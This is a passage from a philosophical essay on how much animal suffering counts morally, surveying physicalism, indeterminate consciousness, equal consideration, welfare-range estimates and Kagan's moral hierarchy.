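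People who are unsure which weight is right may want to average over the possibilities. In his 2009 post, Tomasik pointed out how much difference this makes. Someone might think an insect most likely suffers a thousandth as much as a human. But if they also think there is a one-in-five chance that it suffers at least half as much as a human, the average is at least a tenth of a human's suffering.

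The average also depends on the unit. Suppose that a bee's pain is equally likely to count as much as a human's or a hundredth as much. If we measure in human pains, the bee's counts for 0.505 on average. If we measure in bee pains, the human's counts for 50.5 on average, so the bee's counts for only about a fiftieth as much. *Welfare and moral weights* argues for using human welfare as the unit, because the kinds of welfare we value directly are based on our own. In this example, that choice makes the bee's pain count about 25 times as much as it would if we measured in bee pains.

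## Does consciousness matter less if physicalism is true?

Anyone who asks how much a bee's pain counts, if the bee is conscious, assumes that consciousness matters morally. Physicalism may put that assumption in doubt too. Consciousness would be a complicated physical property with many similar neighbors, rather than the basic property, unlike anything else in a brain, that property dualists take it to be. It is then less obvious why moral status should depend on having this property rather than a similar one.

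A forum post, *Morality without Consciousness*, illustrates the worry with aliens made of goo. Humans point a consciousness detector at the aliens, and it registers nothing. The aliens have a detector for some equally mysterious property of their own minds, and it finds nothing in the humans. Each side could insist that its own property is what matters. The post suggests basing ethics on creatures' preferences instead.

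### One property among many

Geoffrey Lee (2012) develops the worry more carefully in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*. He argues that if consciousness is a complex physical property, no single deep divide separates conscious beings from everything else. Different creatures instead have properties from a family of similar ones, which play similar roles and are about equally significant. He calls this view deflationary pluralism. (Andrew Y. Lee, who defends degrees of consciousness, is a different person.)

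Suppose that lobsters only just count as conscious, and that another community uses the word "conscious" almost as we do but draws the line slightly higher, so that it excludes lobsters. We both agree that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive if they feel conscious pain. We conclude that boiling them is wrong, and the other community concludes that it is fine. Most people would say that the other community has missed something important. A deflationary pluralist can reply that the other community's concept is as good as ours, because a property with a slightly different boundary is unlikely to be much less significant.

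The differences could also be larger. Perhaps human consciousness consists of neurons firing in step about forty times a second, which combines information from different parts of the brain. Aliens without neurons might combine information just as well by other means. On this view, they would not be conscious, but they would have something that served the same function and might be just as significant.

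Lee's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If physicalism is true, consciousness has a complex physical nature that introspection does not reveal.
2. How significant a complex property is depends on its nature and its physical surroundings.
3. So someone who knew this nature from the outside could judge the significance of consciousness better than we can by introspection.
4. From the outside, consciousness looks no more significant than several similar properties.
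5. Therefore, if physicalism is true, we have reason to think that consciousness is not uniquely significant.

Lee supports the fourth step by imagining a scientist who has no experiences but knows exactly how human and alien brains work. He doubts that this scientist would find anything special about the humans.

Derek Parfit considered a similar view and rejected it. He thought that if a strange creature wriggles after an injury, whether it is in great pain can't be a merely verbal question. One can also reverse the reasoning and argue that, since we know from our own case that consciousness matters, whatever physical property it turns out to be must matter too. John Hawthorne objects that judging properties from the outside would devalue far too much. If truth is a complex relation between sentences and the world, there must be other relations very like it, but someone who wonders whether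 their hair is on fire still wants to know the truth. Lee replies that it is hard to see how introspection could reveal a property's significance while hiding its nature.

Lee defends his argument in detail only for descriptive significance, his term for how deep a division in nature a property marks. Moral significance may be different. Being an electron marks a very deep division in nature, but that gives nobody a reason to care about electrons for their own sake. Pain could be bad because of how it feels, even if it marks no deep division in nature.

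Even if the argument does extend to ethics, it need not make consciousness matter less. If the aliens have something just as significant, we have a reason to care about them as well as one another.

### Which property is consciousness?

Birch (2022) raises a different problem in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*. He starts from a principle that he hopes people with different moral theories can accept. If a being's interests register in its conscious experience, they deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. The principle leaves open whether the second being's interests count a little or not at all, and whether "higher priority" means extra weight or absolute precedence.

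Consciousness alone does not seem to be enough for this priority. Andrew Lee gives the example of an animal whose only experience is of slight brightness. Having that experience would hardly give the animal a stronger claim on us. Pleasure and pain don't seem to be necessary for the priority. Birch considers an extreme version of the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant but have goals and know when they succeed or fail. He thinks it would be wrong to destroy such a being for no reason. He concludes that what matters is whether a being experiences its interests being met or thwarted, and allows that there may be no deeper explanation of why this matters.

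With many animals, the main open question is whether they are conscious. In an experiment by Robyn Crook, octopuses injected with acid groomed the injured spot. They came to avoid the chamber where they had been injured and to prefer one where they had spent time after a local anaesthetic. They evidently treated the injury as bad, but Birch's principle also requires that they felt it.

Birch argues that on type-B physicalism, a popular form of the view, there may be no fact about whether they did. Type-B physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but hold that consciousness is physical. They think that much of what introspection suggests about consciousness is false, so introspection can't settle which physical property the word "consciousness" refers to. The word must refer to whatever property people track when they notice, for example, that they are conscious of the blue sky but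 not of digesting their breakfast.

Following Papineau, Birch argues that people track at least two such properties: a functional property, F, such as having information in a global workspace, and N, the neural mechanism that carries out F in human brains. In people the two always occur together, so our use of the word "consciousness" gives no reason to pick one over the other. But birds, fish and octopuses may have F without N, because N probably depends on the neocortex, which only mammals have. An animal with F but not N is conscious if "consciousness" refers to F, but not if it refers to N. If nothing settles which it refers to, there is no fact about whether the animal is conscious.

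The choice between F and N could leave most animals other than mammals without a definite status. This is a much bigger problem than a blurred boundary of the kind Schwitzgebel describes. Birch calls blurred boundaries a mild form of indeterminacy, because probably only a few living species fall in the blurred area.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests settling the question by supposing that a word refers to the property that explains why predictions using it succeed. For instance, people predict that they are more likely to remember something they saw consciously than something they saw unconsciously. Birch replies that F and N explain this success equally well, F in terms of information and N in terms of neurons. Successful predictions about insects might favour F, but we can't count them as successes without first assuming that F is consciousness.

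Birch thinks that dualists do not straightforwardly face this problem. They hold that consciousness has the special nature it seems to have, so the word refers to a distinct property. They may not know which animals have that property, but they can say that there is an answer.

### Two arguments against the moral importance of consciousness

François Kammerer goes further than Birch and argues that consciousness probably has no special moral importance. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, sets out two of Kammerer's arguments and replies to both. The first concerns indeterminacy:

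1. For a wide range of beings, there is no fact about whether they are conscious.
2. If moral status depends on consciousness, there is then no fact about whether those beings have moral status.
3. But it is not true that so many beings have an indeterminate moral status.
4. Therefore, moral status does not depend on consciousness.

The third premise rests on the thought that our obligations to birds can't depend on an arbitrary decision about how to use a word.

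Dung replies that the first premise depends on type-B physicalism. Type-A physicalists hold that ordinary beliefs help fix what our concept of consciousness refers to, as they do for other concepts. For example, the belief that water is a clear, odourless liquid helps pick out H₂O, even though some water is cloudy. Similarly, we believe that people are usually conscious of the objects they report seeing, and that a machine that only looked up its answers in a giant table would not be conscious. If most of our beliefs about consciousness concern what it does, "consciousness" may refer to F, in which case birds that have F are conscious.

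Some borderline cases would remain, but Dung thinks ethics can tolerate them. Suppose you ought to give ten dollars a month to charity but have no duty to give a million. One cent can't plausibly make the difference between having a duty and not having one, so for some amounts it must be indeterminate whether you ought to give that much. Basing moral status on preferences or rationality instead of consciousness would not avoid borderline cases, because if physicalism is true, preferences and rationality have them too.

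The weak point in Dung's reply is his reason for preferring type-A physicalism. He argues that type-B physicalism, the moral importance of consciousness and mostly determinate moral status cannot all be true, and that type-B physicalism is the most contentious of the three. Birch refuses to argue this way because he thinks it would be wishful thinking to reject a theory of the mind for its bleak moral consequences. Physicalists who already doubt that zombies are conceivable can readily accept Dung's solution, but the others need an independent reason to change their minds.

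Kammerer's second argument concerns introspection:

1. If physicalism is true, beliefs about consciousness that rest on introspection are unjustified.
2. The belief that consciousness matters morally rests on introspection.
3. Therefore, if physicalism is true, that belief is unjustified.

On introspection, consciousness seems irreducible to anything physical, but physicalists think this impression is mistaken. Kammerer argues that we should not trust our introspective impression that pain is bad either. He regards any other reasons to think that consciousness matters as no more secure than those behind many moral beliefs that people later abandoned. Tomasik similarly tries to explain away equal weight as a product of dualist confusion, but Kammerer challenges the belief that consciousness matters at all.

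Dung answers that introspection can be wrong about some things and right about others. Physicalists agree that people usually know when they are in pain or seeing a red tomato. Someone in pain may think "whatever this is, it's bad". That thought doesn't imply that the pain is non-physical, so physicalism gives no reason to doubt it. Dung also points to evidence that doesn't depend on introspection alone, such as our judgement that surgery is much less bad for an anaesthetised patient than for one who feels the knife.

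This means we can't infer from physicalism that such judgements are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they are reliable. It also doesn't solve Birch's problem. Even if I know that *this* is bad, I still don't know whether "this" refers to F or N, so I don't know whether a bird can have it.

### Do other mental capacities matter as much?

In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) also argues that consciousness matters less than most philosophers think, but his case does not depend on physicalism. He compares consciousness with what Ned Block calls access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and controlling action. A being might have access consciousness without feeling anything.

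Levy argues that many of the features that supposedly make consciousness special also belong to access consciousness. Uriah Kriegel bases human dignity partly on the fact that only you can have your experiences. But a silent thought about giraffes is just as private, whether or not it feels like anything. Gwen Bradford describes a prisoner who would be much better off if he were aware that his children were flourishing, but Levy points out that the prisoner lacks information.

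Another of Kriegel's thought experiments is harder to explain away. God offers you a life of brilliant achievements on condition that you never feel anything again. Kriegel thinks that, for him, such a life would be no better than being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy suggests that this reaction may reflect modern values, since the heroes of the *Iliad* prized glory above life and might have welcomed the offer. But he acknowledges that they may have valued consciousness highly but glory even more.

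Some philosophers hold that consciousness makes a being inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice it just to benefit others. Levy's main objection is that mice are almost certainly conscious, so this view would make it wrong to trap even a few of them to protect grain that many people need.

Saying that people have richer experiences doesn't clearly solve the problem. A mantis shrimp has at least twelve kinds of light-sensitive cell, compared with our three types of colour receptor, and for all we know its visual experience is richer than ours. Levy concludes that if people should come before mice, it must be for some other reason, perhaps that people's thinking is more complex.

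This objection shows at most that consciousness isn't enough to make a being inviolable, not that a being with no experiences can matter for its own sake. Andrew Lee's *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* denies that such a being could even have a welfare. His *Speciesism and Sentientism* (2022) argues that drawing a moral line at consciousness is not like drawing one at species, because some non-humans clearly have interests but no non-conscious thing clearly does. Mogensen's *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025) defends a position between Levy's and Lee's, on which autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it.

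Levy thinks that pain is bad largely because of how it feels, which limits how far his argument applies to animals. A person's plans and projects might matter even if nobody felt anything. But if more of a mouse's interests than ours concern comfort and pain, consciousness could account for most of what matters in its life, even if it accounts for less of what matters in ours.

### A physicalist who still cares about consciousness

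*2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser, 2017) shows how someone can hold a thoroughly physicalist view and still give consciousness a central place in ethics. Muehlhauser wrote it to help Open Philanthropy decide which animals to take into account. He accepts the computational view and assumes that consciousness has a fuzzy boundary.

He also assumes a form of illusionism. He thinks experience seems to have properties that no account of the brain's workings could capture, but it has no such properties, just as our visual field seems to have no gap although each eye has a blind spot. He still holds that there is something it is like to be a person and probably nothing it is like to be a chess computer, and that this difference matters morally. Frankish (2024), in *The ethical implications of illusionism*, likewise argues that consciousness can ground ethical value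 even if illusionism is true.

Muehlhauser treats moral judgements as predictions of what he would value if he knew more and had thought more carefully. He does not try to prove that moral status must begin at consciousness. He expects that as science advances, the idea of consciousness will break down into many separate capacities, and people will be able to say more precisely which ones they care about. For him, the question of why consciousness matters is therefore partly about his own values, and a discovery about the brain could change his answer.

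He found no existing theory of consciousness convincing, so he compared species on a long list of features that might indicate it. He concluded that mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be. He described his probabilities as "made-up" and hard to justify.

These probabilities don't determine moral weight. Suppose, in Muehlhauser's example, that the same money could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 trout or 100 people. If the chance that trout are conscious is 0.6 (an invented figure), the expected number of conscious trout helped is 6,000. If a conscious trout's gain counts for a hundredth of a person's, helping the trout is equivalent to helping 60 people, so it is better to help the people. If it counts for a tenth, helping the trout is equivalent to helping 600 people, so it is better to help the trout.

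Fuzziness makes these probabilities hard to interpret. If a trout is a borderline case, 0.6 can't be the chance that it is determinately conscious. Muehlhauser admits that fuzziness makes it difficult even to formulate the question of which animals are conscious, and he quotes Daniel Dennett, who compares it to asking whether any birds are wise. On Muehlhauser's approach to ethics, we could perhaps read 0.6 as the chance that he would care about the trout in the relevant way if he understood its brain.

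### What to do about a borderline snail

Suppose a mouse is determinately conscious and a snail is a borderline case. The mouse's pain counts for 60, and the snail's would too if the snail were determinately conscious. The table shows how many such snails it would take for their combined pain to outweigh the mouse's.

| Treatment of the snail | How much its pain counts | Snails needed to outweigh the mouse |
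|---|---|---|
| No status | 0 | no number is enough |
| Full status | 60 | 2 |
| Partial status, with a multiplier of 0.1 | 6 | 11 |
| Indeterminate status | no definite amount | no definite number |

Giving the snail no status requires a reason to treat "not determinately conscious" like "determinately not conscious". One possible reason is a rule Birch adapts from the philosopher Robert Williams, which permits any choice that is not determinately wrong. A gardener may then ignore the snail's pain. But the rule also permits the gardener to treat the snail as conscious, and it requires them to stick to whichever policy they choose. That may be tolerable for a few snails. But if Birch is right about F and N, a person's first decision about a bird could commit them to a policy on fish, insects and possibly robots.

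In a true borderline case, there is no hidden suffering that we might be overlooking, so full status can't rest on the caution that often makes sense when we don't know whether an animal can suffer. It requires us to say instead that being determinately conscious makes no moral difference. A rescuer who could save only one of the mouse and the snail from torture would have no reason on this ground to choose the mouse. Birch finds this implausible because determinate obligations seem to take priority over indeterminate ones.

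Partial status gives the mouse priority but requires a multiplier, and Birch sees no obvious non-arbitrary way to choose one. A multiplier of one-tenth would not mean that the snail has a one-in-ten chance of being determinately conscious. If it is indeterminate whether the snail feels anything, it is also indeterminate how strongly it feels it, so we would have to use the strength its pain would have if we counted the snail as conscious. Birch also considers dropping the multiplier and always putting the mouse's interests first, but then even the mouse's mildest discomfort would outweigh the agony of a million snails.

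Both versions look worse if they apply to every animal without N, since they would then put birds below mammals just because birds' brains carry out F with different neurons. Birch imagines birds that evolve human-level thought and develop their own concept of consciousness, which is indeterminate between F and the mechanism in their brains. Those birds could use the same reasoning to put humans below birds.

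Someone who says that the snail's status is indeterminate avoids inventing a number, but must accept that there may be no fact about whether killing it wrongs it. Dung's charity example suggests that such indeterminacy is ordinary in ethics. But the gardener still has to decide whether to put down poison. Birch therefore distinguishes what is objectively obligatory, which may be indeterminate, from what someone ought to decide. To answer the second question, the gardener has to adopt a rule for treating the snail in one of the other ways.

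In *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, Levy (2020) argues that mental states can help give an insect moral standing even if they don't feel like anything, and that it is easier to establish that an insect has such states than that it is conscious. If the same is true of snails, the gardener has another way to decide. The gardener can ask what the snail wants, learns and tries to avoid, and may have some reason to spare it even though it is a borderline case of consciousness. But this requires accepting that frustrating a creature's desires can wrong it even if it feels nothing.

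## Can equal weight be defended without dualism?

A snail that is borderline conscious is a hard case on almost any moral view, but a mouse is almost certainly conscious, so the question is whether its pain counts as much as an equally strong pain in a person. Peter Singer argues in *All Animals Are Equal* that it does, and his argument does not mention souls. His principle of equal consideration of interests holds that similar interests have the same weight, whoever has them.

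### Like pains count alike

Singer points out that people differ in intelligence, strength and kindness, and even in how much pleasure and pain they can feel. If the case for equality depended on people being equal in fact, we would have to give it up. Singer therefore treats equality as "a moral idea, not an assertion of fact". He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's property or persons. If greater intelligence doesn't entitle one human to use another, Singer asks how it could entitle humans to use other animals.

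Equal consideration can require different treatment. Concern for children growing up in America requires teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require only food, space and the company of other pigs. Singer also accepts that nobody can compare suffering across species precisely. He thinks people would have to change their diets and farming methods radically even if they spared animals suffering only when humans clearly had much less at stake.

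In the earlier formula, Singer sets *c* at 1 for every creature that can suffer. His reasons are moral and do not rely on any claim about what consciousness is made of, so he does not need the premise that no creature is more conscious than another. On his view, a person's pain and a mouse's pain count equally if they feel equally bad, even if the person is more conscious.

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, explains why a utilitarian like Singer doesn't need to say which beings are equals. To find the best policy, a utilitarian needs to know how strong each interest is and what they add up to, but not whose they are. Many other moral theories do need to say which beings are equals. For example, some philosophers think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If they include animals, a rat will nearly always take priority over a person,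 because a rat's life cannot go as well as a person's. Arneson finds that implausible.

Singer's principle of equal consideration has awkward results of its own. It implies that if we had to give a child a toothache or a rat a slightly worse one, we should spare the rat. Singer accepts this and thinks common sense is a poor guide here. He can still favour the child when the child has more at stake, such as the chance to learn arithmetic. But Arneson points out that a creative genius also has richer interests than an average person. This makes little difference if pleasure is all that matters, but if great intellectual achievements matter far more than anything else, equal consideration could give a few people most of society's help.

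Singer's argument is stronger as a challenge than as a proof. He says that a difference in ability gives no "logically compelling reason" for a difference in consideration, but there might still be a good moral reason. A more direct defence is that pain is bad because of how it feels, and an equally strong pain feels just as bad in a mouse as in a human. People who reject equal weight have to explain what else makes the human's pain worse.

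### Counting everyone above a line

Non-utilitarian philosophers have usually looked for a trait that makes people equal, but most candidates, such as rationality, come in degrees. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, answers this with a range property. Some points inside a circle are closer to its centre than others, but they are all equally inside it. Similarly, Rawls thinks that anyone who can form a plan of life and has at least a minimal capacity for a sense of justice is owed equal justice. Someone with an exceptional sense of justice might make a good judge, but has no claim to greater liberty.

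Someone could treat consciousness as a range property too. Every conscious creature would then have equal status, even if some were more conscious than others.

Arneson objects that ignoring the differences inside the circle looks arbitrary. If height gave tall beings a higher moral status than short ones, and everyone over six feet belonged to the top class, it would be hard to see why someone seven feet tall shouldn't rank above someone six feet one. Blurring the boundary would help with people close to six feet, but it would not explain why extra height stops mattering. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, calls this the variations objection and notes that appealing to a range property does not answer it unless someone can explain why the variations are irrelevant.

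Rawls has a reason to give people equal rights even though their abilities differ. He thinks of justice as fair terms that people could agree to and live by, so what matters is whether someone can take part. Differences in ability seem to call for different rights mainly when the aim is to maximise something, such as total welfare, and his theory has no such aim. But this reason doesn't extend to mice, which cannot take part in an agreement. Rawls says his theory leaves out our duties to animals, although he thinks we have duties of compassion to them because they can feel pleasure and pain.

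A defender of equal weight for mice needs a different reason. One possibility is that consciousness makes a pain matter, but only the pain's strength affects how much it matters.

Arneson also considers basing equal status on a trait that has no degrees. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are beings with desires about which of their own desires should move them to act. A creature either has such a desire or doesn't. But Arneson imagines a species of deer that, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its ordinary desire to graze and wants that desire to stop. These deer are otherwise ordinary, and giving them a much higher status than other deer would be odd. So a trait can be all-or-nothing and still be too trivial to support equality. An indivisible soul would avoid the variations objection, but a dualist would still have to explain why having one matters.

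### Harry and Sam

Another defence of equal weight starts from what an experience means to the creature that has it. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines Harry, a human doing jumping jacks to music. Harry's knee starts to hurt, and 500 neurons send pain signals. The music and exercise also produce 500 pleasant signals, so he isn't sure whether to stop. A minute later, the pain signals fall to 50, and he decides his knee doesn't really hurt any more.

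Sam is a snail moving towards something that arouses him, with five pleasant signals in his nervous system. An experimenter gives him a shock that produces 50 pain signals, and he recoils at once. Harry barely notices 50 pain signals, but they may be among the worst pains Sam has felt recently.

The example is a good objection to measuring suffering by the number of signals, because the same number can have very different effects in two animals. It is a weaker argument for treating Sam's pain as equal to Harry's worst pain. Sam's shock outweighs everything else he feels, but it could do so without being as intense as Harry's worst pain if Sam's other feelings are faint.

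The researcher Carl Shulman makes a similar point. Suppose someone turned all of Harry's pleasures and pains down to a tenth of their strength. The mildest feelings might disappear, but Harry would still make much the same choices about what to eat and where to go. He would, however, remember his earlier experiences as more intense. So how a pain compares with a creature's other feelings does not determine how strong it is.

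Tomasik replies that Harry is comparing his feelings only with his own past. If someone weakened Sam's feelings, Sam would also report that they used to be stronger, if he could report anything. Harry's memory therefore doesn't show whether Sam's feelings were weaker than Harry's to begin with. This is a fair limit on what the example shows, but it doesn't make the argument from Sam's point of view succeed. If one creature's feelings can change in strength while keeping the same order of importance, two creatures' feelings might differ in the same way.

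### The branch predictor

Tomasik also describes a case that seems to reduce the argument to absurdity. A branch predictor is a circuit in a computer processor that guesses which way a program will go next, so that the processor can start work early. We can think of it as a very simple agent whose only goal is to guess correctly. It can only succeed or fail, so every wrong guess is its worst possible outcome. But a wrong guess seems trivial compared with a predator tearing a conscious zebra to pieces, which is close to the zebra's worst possible outcome.

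One reply is to describe the branch predictor's goal differently. If the goal is to minimise delay, an ordinary mistake is only a small setback, and the worst outcome would be an endless delay. Another reply is to give equal weight only to agents above some minimum level of complexity. Tomasik finds this less attractive than a gradual scale because a tiny difference in complexity near the minimum would have an enormous moral effect.

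A defender of equal weight can also reply that a branch predictor feels nothing and so has no pain to count. But the same problem arises for a very simple conscious creature. An animal might be able to feel nothing except a faint itch. The itch would then be the worst thing that could happen to it, and would be its whole mental life while it lasted. If importance from the creature's own point of view determined moral weight, the itch would count as much as torture does for a person.

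Singer's principle avoids this result because it gives the itch the same weight as an equally faint itch in a person. This makes equal consideration easier to defend than the view that every creature's worst experience counts the same.

### Unequal abilities among humans

One objection to giving simpler minds less weight is that it could also mean giving some humans less weight than others. Tomasik asks whether people with permanent intellectual disabilities matter less if more complex brains matter more. Men also have slightly larger brains than women on average, but hardly anyone thinks a man's headache counts for more than a woman's.

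Someone who favours complexity can reply that treating all people as equals has good effects, because it prevents resentment and guards against the abuses that have followed from ranking people. They can add that the differences among humans are small compared with those between humans and insects. But this reply gives the wrong kind of reason, because if two children have equally painful burns and one has an intellectual disability, their pains seem to matter equally in themselves, whatever the social effects of saying otherwise.

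Belonging to the human species does not by itself justify giving all humans a higher status. Arneson asks us to imagine aliens that look like green slime but think and act as rationally as people do. It would be wrong to treat them as inferior just because they belong to another species. If status depends on rationality instead, some animals will rank above some humans. Jeremy Bentham observed that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. If intelligence cannot be fairly compared across species, people cannot claim that human intelligence is superior.

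Tomasik gives another reason to doubt that intelligence affects how much suffering matters. People sometimes dismiss moths for repeatedly flying at a lamp. But a depressed person may similarly fail to seek a treatment that would help, and a far more intelligent being might find the solution obvious. We would not want that being to care less about the person's depression because the person missed the solution.

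These cases support equal weight for equal pains, but they do not show that a moth's pain is ever as strong as a person's. They also do not rule out other ways of ranking species. Someone could accept that intelligence does not affect the value of relieving pain and still think it makes a being's life more valuable as a whole.

### Counting brains and agents

Tomasik sees merit in both approaches and is inclined to care about brain size as well as individual agents. Suppose a scientist removes half of your brain, puts it in another body and helps both halves adapt. There are now two people, and each gets a vote. Tomasik suspects that most people would give the two of them more moral concern than the original person, though perhaps not exactly twice as much.

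He gives no formula, but a simple one shows what a mixture might involve. Let a share *a* of a typical human's weight come from being an agent, and let the rest depend on brain size:

weight = *a* + (1 − *a*) × brain size as a fraction of a human's

If *a* is one-half, each of the two people in the example has a weight of 0.75. Together they count for 1.5, which fits the intuition. But a cockroach, if it counts as an agent, then has a weight of about one-half. Tomasik feels that a human matters at most a hundred times as much as a cockroach, and *a* could be as low as 0.01 and still match that feeling. Splitting the brain would then raise the total only from 1 to 1.01.

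With this formula, no choice of *a* can give a cockroach a very low weight and also make two half-brains count for much more than one whole brain. A more complicated formula could do both, for instance by letting agency come in degrees. But then being an individual agent would no longer give every creature an equal starting point.

### Estimating welfare ranges

Equal consideration leaves open the empirical question of how strongly different animals can feel. Rethink Priorities has tried to answer it by estimating welfare ranges. Jason Schukraft distinguished a creature's capacity for welfare from its moral status in his 2020 work for the organisation, and Bob Fischer later led the project that produced the estimates.

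The project's researchers assumed that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so they searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for about 90 traits that might be related to intensity, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour. They then used several models to turn the results into scores. Some models gave higher scores to animals that shared more of the traits with humans. Another was based on the idea that simpler minds might feel pain more strongly because there is less else in them to dilute it.

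To account for uncertainty about whether an animal is sentient, we multiply the welfare range it would have if sentient by the probability that it is sentient. Suppose that a shrimp, if sentient, has a welfare range a tenth as wide as a human's, and that there is a 40 percent chance that it is sentient. Its adjusted welfare range is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. This figure averages over two possibilities, that shrimp have a range a tenth as wide as ours and that they feel nothing at all, so it does not mean that they feel things at 4 percent of human strength.

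The table gives some of the adjusted estimates that Rethink Priorities published in January 2023. A human's welfare range is 1, and the low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Animal | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Honeybee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
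| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The medians differ widely, but they are so uncertain that most of the ranges overlap. Rethink Priorities described the figures as placeholders. It suspected that the fish scored lower than pigs and chickens largely because scientists had studied them less. It thought that these vertebrates' welfare ranges were probably within a factor of ten of a human's, if the animals are sentient and only pleasure and pain matter.

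An animal with a narrower welfare range can still have pains that count in full. Suppose that a person's worst possible pain has an intensity of 9 and a hen's an intensity of 3. The hen's worst pain counts for less than the person's, but as much as a human pain of the same intensity and duration. In the formula, *c* is 1 for both, and only the maximum intensity differs.

We also can't use the ratio between two welfare ranges as a discount for every injury, because the same injury may bring a hen, like Sam the snail, close to its limit without bringing a human close to theirs. If the worst possible pain has an intensity of 3 for a hen and 9 for a person, and a broken leg brings the hen to its limit but the person only a third of the way to theirs, both pains have an intensity of 3 and count equally.

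Fischer's 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, revised the estimates, and Rethink Priorities now endorses the book's figures. These welfare ranges differ much less between species than neuron counts do. A welfare range ten times as wide corresponds to roughly 200,000 times as many neurons. On this pattern, a shrimp with a millionth as many neurons as a person would have about 7 percent of a person's range.

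Critics of the approach doubt that a list of abilities can reveal how strongly an animal feels. Play might be good evidence that an animal feels pleasure without indicating how intense the pleasure is. Fewer abilities could even go with stronger feelings. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that a less intelligent animal might need a stronger pain to learn the same lesson. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* raises the questions of how cognitive and emotional complexity relate to the range of intensity, and whether the range is the right thing to measure. Two animals could have the same range but spend their lives at very different points within it.

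The assumption that only pleasure and pain matter is also controversial, since it leaves out goods such as friendship and knowledge, which may matter more in human lives. Fischer replies with the case of Tim, who is being tortured but has friends, knowledge and many achievements. Tim's life does not seem to be going well at that moment. If so, those other goods cannot enormously outweigh the harm of intense pain, and including them should not change the estimates drastically. But this compares those goods with agony only at one time. They might still make a large difference over a lifetime, which is what matters most when deciding whose life to save.

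### Kagan's hierarchy

Kagan thinks that even accurate welfare ranges would leave out something important. In his terms, Singer is a unitarian, someone who thinks that people and animals share a single moral status. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, argues instead that animals count, but count for less than people, and that some animals count for less than others. His argument has two premises:

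1. The psychological features that give a being moral standing come in degrees.
2. Unless something special prevents it, beings that have more of these features count for more.

These premises do not require consciousness to come in degrees. A person could outrank an equally conscious mouse, as in Kagan's toothache case, so even someone who believes in indivisible souls could accept the hierarchy.

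A unitarian can answer that the second premise counts the same difference twice. A person's greater capacities already give them more to lose from death or imprisonment. It is less clear why an ability to write poetry should also make a toothache matter more when it doesn't make the tooth hurt more. Kagan's premise is only a presumption, and someone who thinks the badness of pain depends entirely on how it feels has reason to reject it in this case.

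Kagan defends a hierarchy partly by claiming that it fits our intuitions about particular cases better than unitarianism does. In a review of Kagan's book, Sebo (2019) agrees with nearly all of its individual arguments but rejects its conclusions because he rejects this use of intuitions. The self-interest that DeGrazia and Millum warn about is one reason to distrust such intuitions. Allegri thinks the disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because equal consideration already lets people prioritize humans when humans have more at stake.

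The hierarchy also has implications that trouble Kagan. It allows for superior beings whose interests would count for more than ours, which he finds humbling but acceptable. It also implies that humans with very severe cognitive impairments have a lower status than other people. Kagan softens this by suggesting that someone's status may be higher because they could have been a person in the full sense, even if they never will be. But it is hard to see why a capacity someone could have had should make their actual pain matter more.

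Ordinary adults also differ in their abilities, so they would seem to differ slightly in status. Kagan answers that moral rules have to suit the people who use them, and people cannot reliably sort one another, or animals, into dozens of ranks. He therefore expects the best rules to have about half a dozen levels at most, with all ordinary adults on the same level. Great apes and dolphins might come next, followed by dogs and pigs, then rabbits and cows, then fish and reptiles, and finally insects. An exceptional individual could move up. If a vitamin made a golden retriever able to write poetry and discuss its plans for next summer, it should have the same status as a person.

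Each level works like one of Rawls's range properties. Kagan answers the variations objection by arguing that people would make too many mistakes if they tried to track the variations. But this answer makes human equality depend on human limitations. If a cheap and accurate test of mental capacities became available, his reason for ignoring the differences between people would be weaker.

The same reasoning could favour fewer levels. Kagan allows that a single status for everyone might turn out to be best if people were bad enough at drawing distinctions, though he thinks they can at least distinguish persons from other animals. He says people almost universally underestimate what animals can think and feel. If that is right, people who apply a hierarchy will tend to put animals too low. Kagan worries about this kind of misuse, and says his view does not come close to justifying how people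 treat animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".
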